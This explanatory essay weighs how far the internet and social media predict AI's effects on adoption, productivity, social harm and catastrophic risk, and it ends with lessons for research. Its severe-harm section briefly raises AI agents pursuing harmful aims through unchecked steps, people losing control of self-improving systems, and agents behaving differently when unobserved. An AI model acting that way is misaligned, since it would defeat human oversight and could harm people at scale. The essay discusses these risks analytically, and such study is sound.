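Trying a product is also different from relying on it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan points out that the 40% of adults who had used generative AI were using it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The same YouGov survey found that 28% of adults used AI at least once a week, half as many as used it at all.

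In a 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are not much use until your friends join, and with Netflix, which charged a subscription. ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

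The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads. It argues that a hospital may take years to approve software while its doctors quietly ask ChatGPT about their patients, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two surveys almost certainly measured different things, so neither gives a reliable figure for how much doctors depend on AI.

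The AI Futures Project also thinks what matters most is how fast AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt AI. AI companies face little regulation and know their own products well, so the internet's slow spread through ordinary businesses is a poor guide to how fast they will adopt AI.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast this transformation happens. For example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could speed up drug testing, whereas many people end the argument once they have pointed out the delay.

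The internet's history supports the view that AI will raise productivity slowly, since firms seem to have needed years to reorganise around their computers. But harm often requires no reorganisation. Students could join Facebook as soon as it reached their college, and newspapers lost their classified ads even if they were slow to change how they worked. AI could therefore affect teenagers, or take away an industry's customers, well before it visibly affects GDP.

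### Do large transitions hurt people first?

Older history can support a gloomier argument. Farming fed many more people but seems to have left most of them less healthy for thousands of years. Industrial towns offered jobs and cheap goods, but pollution and disease killed many of their children in the mid-1800s. Most of the benefits went to later generations. If AI follows this pattern, it could make life worse for years before making nearly everyone better off.

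Some technologies, such as vaccines and sanitation, are exceptions because they helped people almost immediately. The internet is a borderline case. It first gave more power to individuals, mainly educated ones, and large companies became the biggest beneficiaries only later. Some of its harms also came late, so good results from AI's first few years are weak evidence about the next ten years.

The argument depends on a few cases, and it is easy to choose ones that fit it. The cases also give no useful estimate of how long a bad period might last, since the one that came with farming lasted for thousands of years and the one that came with industry lasted for about a century.

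### Five warnings from social media

*Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2024) argues that AI shares five features through which social media harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization.

Free services sell advertising, and they collect data about everyone because advertisers pay more to reach particular kinds of people. Many users have learned to scroll past adverts in search results. But if a chatbot recommends a toaster, they may not be able to tell whether the toaster is good or the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. A personal assistant would also have far more data about its user than a social network does.

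How closely AI companies follow this path depends on who pays them. A company that charges a flat $20 a month has less reason to keep users chatting than one that shows adverts, because each extra conversation adds to its computing bill without raising its revenue. But many people won't pay much. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median American user wanted only $11.40 to give up AI chatbots for a month. Companies will therefore be tempted to show adverts to people who won't subscribe.

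The warning about virality is that AI makes it easy to produce false stories and fake supporters. Sanders and Schneier mention a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to be using ChatGPT. But people also have to believe the false stories. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that many people had expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but that this had not materialised.

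Lock-in will probably work differently for AI than for social media, because network effects are weaker. People stay on Instagram partly because their friends are there, but a chatbot is useful even to someone whose friends don't use one. The product trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among TikTok users should therefore be less of a problem. An assistant could still be hard to leave because it has learned so much about its user, or because the user treats it as a friend or therapist.

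Competition could create another kind of trap. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in law and scientific research, gains from AI can lead to an arms race that does little for society. Suppose two law firms in a dispute each use AI to file 200 pages instead of 100. Neither can safely go back to 100 on its own, even though the judge has twice as much to read and the result may be the same.

The history of social media gives the least support to the warning about monopoly. TikTok became a major rival to Facebook despite starting much later, and in 2025 a federal court rejected a monopoly claim against Meta. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available, which would make an AI monopoly less likely.

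Sanders and Schneier's most hopeful point is that governments can act earlier on AI than they did on social media. Australia's age limit and Meta's $17 billion settlement came more than twenty years after Facebook launched.

### What can AI do that a website can't?

The internet mostly helped people find information and each other. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that all earlier technologies helped people think, while AI imitates thinking itself. In Norway, broadband made skilled workers more productive and hurt unskilled ones. AI can also do some skilled work, so it could replace the people who gained most from the internet.

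Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI. The reply uses chess as a counterexample. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person working with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone. But by about 2013, the person no longer added anything. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a better guide to work that a computer can check than to nursing or negotiation.

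AI can also carry out many steps without a person directing each one. A feed-ranking algorithm runs without supervision too, but it can only choose posts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how much a model can do alone by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, though on an easier set of tasks.

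AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, they would grow about tenfold (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). By comparison, average connection speeds in the English broadband study described earlier rose by about 35% a year, though the two rates measure different things. A model that can do tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as useful. It still gets about half the tasks of that length wrong, and someone has to find those failures.

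AI is progressing more slowly on work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. In one of their projects, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them.

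The biggest difference may be that AI can help to build better AI. Engineers used the internet to improve it, but it never did the engineering for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this has gone at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up is probably due to AI's contribution to research.

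Outsiders can't fully check this finding. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But if the finding is right, the consequences could be very large. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

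Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI come from laws, people's habits and the time that experiments take, and that AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

### Which past cases should a forecaster use?

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to make a starting estimate for a new case. Someone planning a new kitchen might start from the 12 weeks that similar projects took on average, then add two weeks because the house is old. Starting from past cases helps correct for wishful thinking, but the estimate depends on which cases the forecaster chooses.

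AI could belong with electricity, computers and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that search engines, social media and smartphones are better comparisons for the speed of adoption, because they caught on in years rather than decades. It also expresses doubt that AI belongs in the same class as electricity. It argues that if the future had to resemble the past, no change could be greater than those people have already seen.

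It makes more sense to choose past cases separately for each question about AI than to decide that none apply. It is fair to object to relying on the past alone, but a forecaster who rejects every past case has only intuition left, and early predictions about the internet show how unreliable intuition can be. The internet is a reasonable starting point for forecasting AI's effect on productivity, because firms have to reorganise for AI as they did for computers, but it is a much worse one for forecasting catastrophes.

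### A forecast for productivity

By most of the estimates above, the internet added about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual American productivity growth around the late 1990s.

The early evidence on AI is similar. Narayanan's slides give a gain in American labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, based on AI use in August 2024. Both figures are a quarter of the share of work hours in which people used AI (for the higher figure, 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%), so they imply that AI made people 25% more productive during those hours. Spread over the 21 months since ChatGPT's release, the gain is between 0.07 and 0.5 points a year. These figures are calculated from a survey and assume that workers used the time they saved for more work.

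Several differences between AI and the internet should move the starting estimate.

| Feature of AI | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Most people already have the devices and connections | Higher, especially in the early years |
| It is useful even if nobody else has it | Higher in the early years |
| Firms still have to reorganise | Gains come later, as with computers |
| It can do whole tasks and work for hours without a person | Higher, possibly by a lot |
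| It is improving quickly | Higher in later years |
| Some gains go into arms races between competitors | Lower |
| People use much of it free | Lower in GDP, though not in value to users |

To see how much these differences matter, suppose AI speeds up some of the work that people do and leaves the rest unchanged. If f is the share of working time that AI affects and k is how many times faster that work becomes, then:

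Output per hour is multiplied by 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

For example, say a team has 100 hours of work and AI halves the time needed for 30 of those hours. The team then needs 70 + 15 = 85 hours, so its output per hour rises by about 18%. The table shows the results for different values if AI took ten years to have its full effect.

| Share of work affected | Speed of that work | Output per hour after ten years | Average gain per year |
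|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% faster | 2% higher | 0.2% |
| 30% | 25% faster | 6% higher | 0.6% |
| 30% | Twice as fast | 18% higher | 1.6% |
| 50% | AI does all of it | Twice as high | 7% |
| 90% | AI does all of it | Ten times as high | 26% |

The first row roughly matches what the internet achieved. The last two rows are very different, but even there, the work that AI can't do limits the gains. If people still have to do half of the work at their old speed, output per hour can at most double, however fast AI becomes.

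Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether slow steps such as clinical trials will remain. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to remain unless people reform them. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent AI to help remove these obstacles too, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

A reasonable forecast for the next ten years might start at 0.25 points a year and rise to between 0.5 and 1, because AI can help with more kinds of work than the internet can and needs less new equipment. It should also include perhaps a one in five chance of more than 2 points a year. These numbers are rough judgements, and someone convinced by Cotra's extrapolation would give the last two rows much more weight.

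High productivity growth would not necessarily make most people better off. Output per hour also rises if a company produces the same amount with half its staff and the workers it laid off never find another job.

### A forecast for severe harm

Neither the internet nor social media has caused a global catastrophe (something like the death of a tenth of humanity), but this may be only weak evidence that AI won't.

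The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a risk from few cases. If something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it will happen next time is (s + 1) / (n + 2). With no catastrophes in two cases, that gives 1/4, or 25%. This isn't a credible forecast for AI, because the rule assumes no prior knowledge and two cases add little. Adding 18 other harmless technologies, such as the bicycle and the refrigerator, would lower the estimate to 1/22, or about 5%, even though those technologies provide no evidence about AI.

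Two cases are weak evidence about how dangerous new technologies are. Suppose one theory gives each major new technology a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and another gives it a 10% chance. Two technologies would both avoid catastrophe 98% of the time under the first theory and 81% of the time under the second. A forecaster who began by thinking the theories equally likely should then give the 1% theory a probability of only 55%. Social media are part of the internet, so the two cases are not really independent, and counting them as one would lower that probability to 52%.

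The record is biased as well. If an earlier technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to count it.

The bigger problem with the comparison is that AI could fail in ways the internet couldn't. Both can be used for fraud, blackmail and incitement to violence, and the history of social media gives reason to worry about these dangers. People used Facebook to spread hatred before the mass killings in Myanmar, for example. But that history has no close counterpart to some of AI's other dangers. An AI agent might pursue a harmful aim through many steps that nobody checks, or people might lose control of systems that improve themselves.

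Suppose the dangers AI shares with the internet carry a 1% risk of global catastrophe. The total risk is then about 1.1% if the dangers new to AI carry a 0.1% risk, and about 10.9% if they carry a 10% risk. A long and perfect safety record for the internet could lower the 1% estimate to almost nothing, but it would not help anyone judge whether the risk from the new dangers is 0.1% or 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system's aims conflict with people's, a speculative risk. They mean that its true probability may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare such risks to an asteroid that might hit the Earth, where better measurements soon show whether it will. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the risk from AI is more like the risk of nuclear war, which more research is unlikely to settle.

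The internet's record isn't enough to decide between them. Evidence about AI itself is more useful, such as how AI agents behave when nobody appears to be checking, how often they come close to causing serious damage, and whether safeguards work when someone tries to get around them.

### Lessons about measurement

Even if the effects of AI turn out to be much larger or smaller than those of the internet, researchers can learn from how they studied social media. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 prominent reviews of research on technology and young people's mental health. They describe five mistakes to avoid with AI:

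- Treating a technology as the only cause of a trend because both rose at the same time.
- Asking people how many hours they spend on it, without finding out what they do.
- Studying mostly young people in rich countries, and too few from minorities.
- Presenting correlations as evidence of cause and effect.
- Basing rules on weak findings. The American Academy of Pediatrics dropped its two-hour limit on screen time in 2016 after a review found too little evidence, but the World Health Organization adopted a similar rule in 2019.

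The second mistake would be especially bad with AI, because researchers who asked only about hours would count a child practising fractions with a chatbot the same as one confiding in it late at night. Mansfield and colleagues want researchers to talk to children about how they use AI, and to get records of use from companies or from users who donate their data.

The last point is more controversial. Mansfield and colleagues think that Australia's age limit went further than the evidence justified, while Haidt and Rausch think that waiting for better evidence puts more children at risk. Two of the six researchers on the Mansfield paper declared that they were contributing to a project with Meta. Weak evidence is a good reason to make a rule easy to reverse, but a weaker reason to have no rule, because children may have grown up by the time the studies are finished.

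Researchers also need to study whole groups. Felton suggests that trials that randomly assign groups could help measure the effects of widespread access to generative AI. For example, researchers could give an AI companion to all the students at some schools and none at others. If students began confiding in the chatbot instead of each other, researchers could measure the effect on classmates who never used it.

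AI companies could make research on AI's effects easier by introducing new features in randomly chosen cities first, so that researchers could compare those cities with the rest. Facebook unintentionally allowed a similar comparison when it opened to colleges gradually.

There isn't much time to find people who don't use AI. Mansfield and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found that four in five British teenagers aged 13 to 17 and two in five children aged 7 to 12 were already using generative AI.

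### Lessons about timing

Many of the gains from computers and many of the newspaper closures came late. A small effect of AI on productivity or employment in its first few years would therefore be weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

Social effects are also harder to predict than technical progress. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, published a description of what AI might be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded the second point. Most observers also did not foresee how many people would use chatbots as companions.

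Studies may also be out of date by the time they appear. The largest Facebook and Instagram experiments took place in 2020, but the journal version of their results on mood came out in 2026. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a study that took six years to publish would describe models from twenty doublings ago. Surveys that regularly ask the same questions, as Pew's have about internet use since 2000, can reveal a change while there is still time to respond, though they can't show what caused it.
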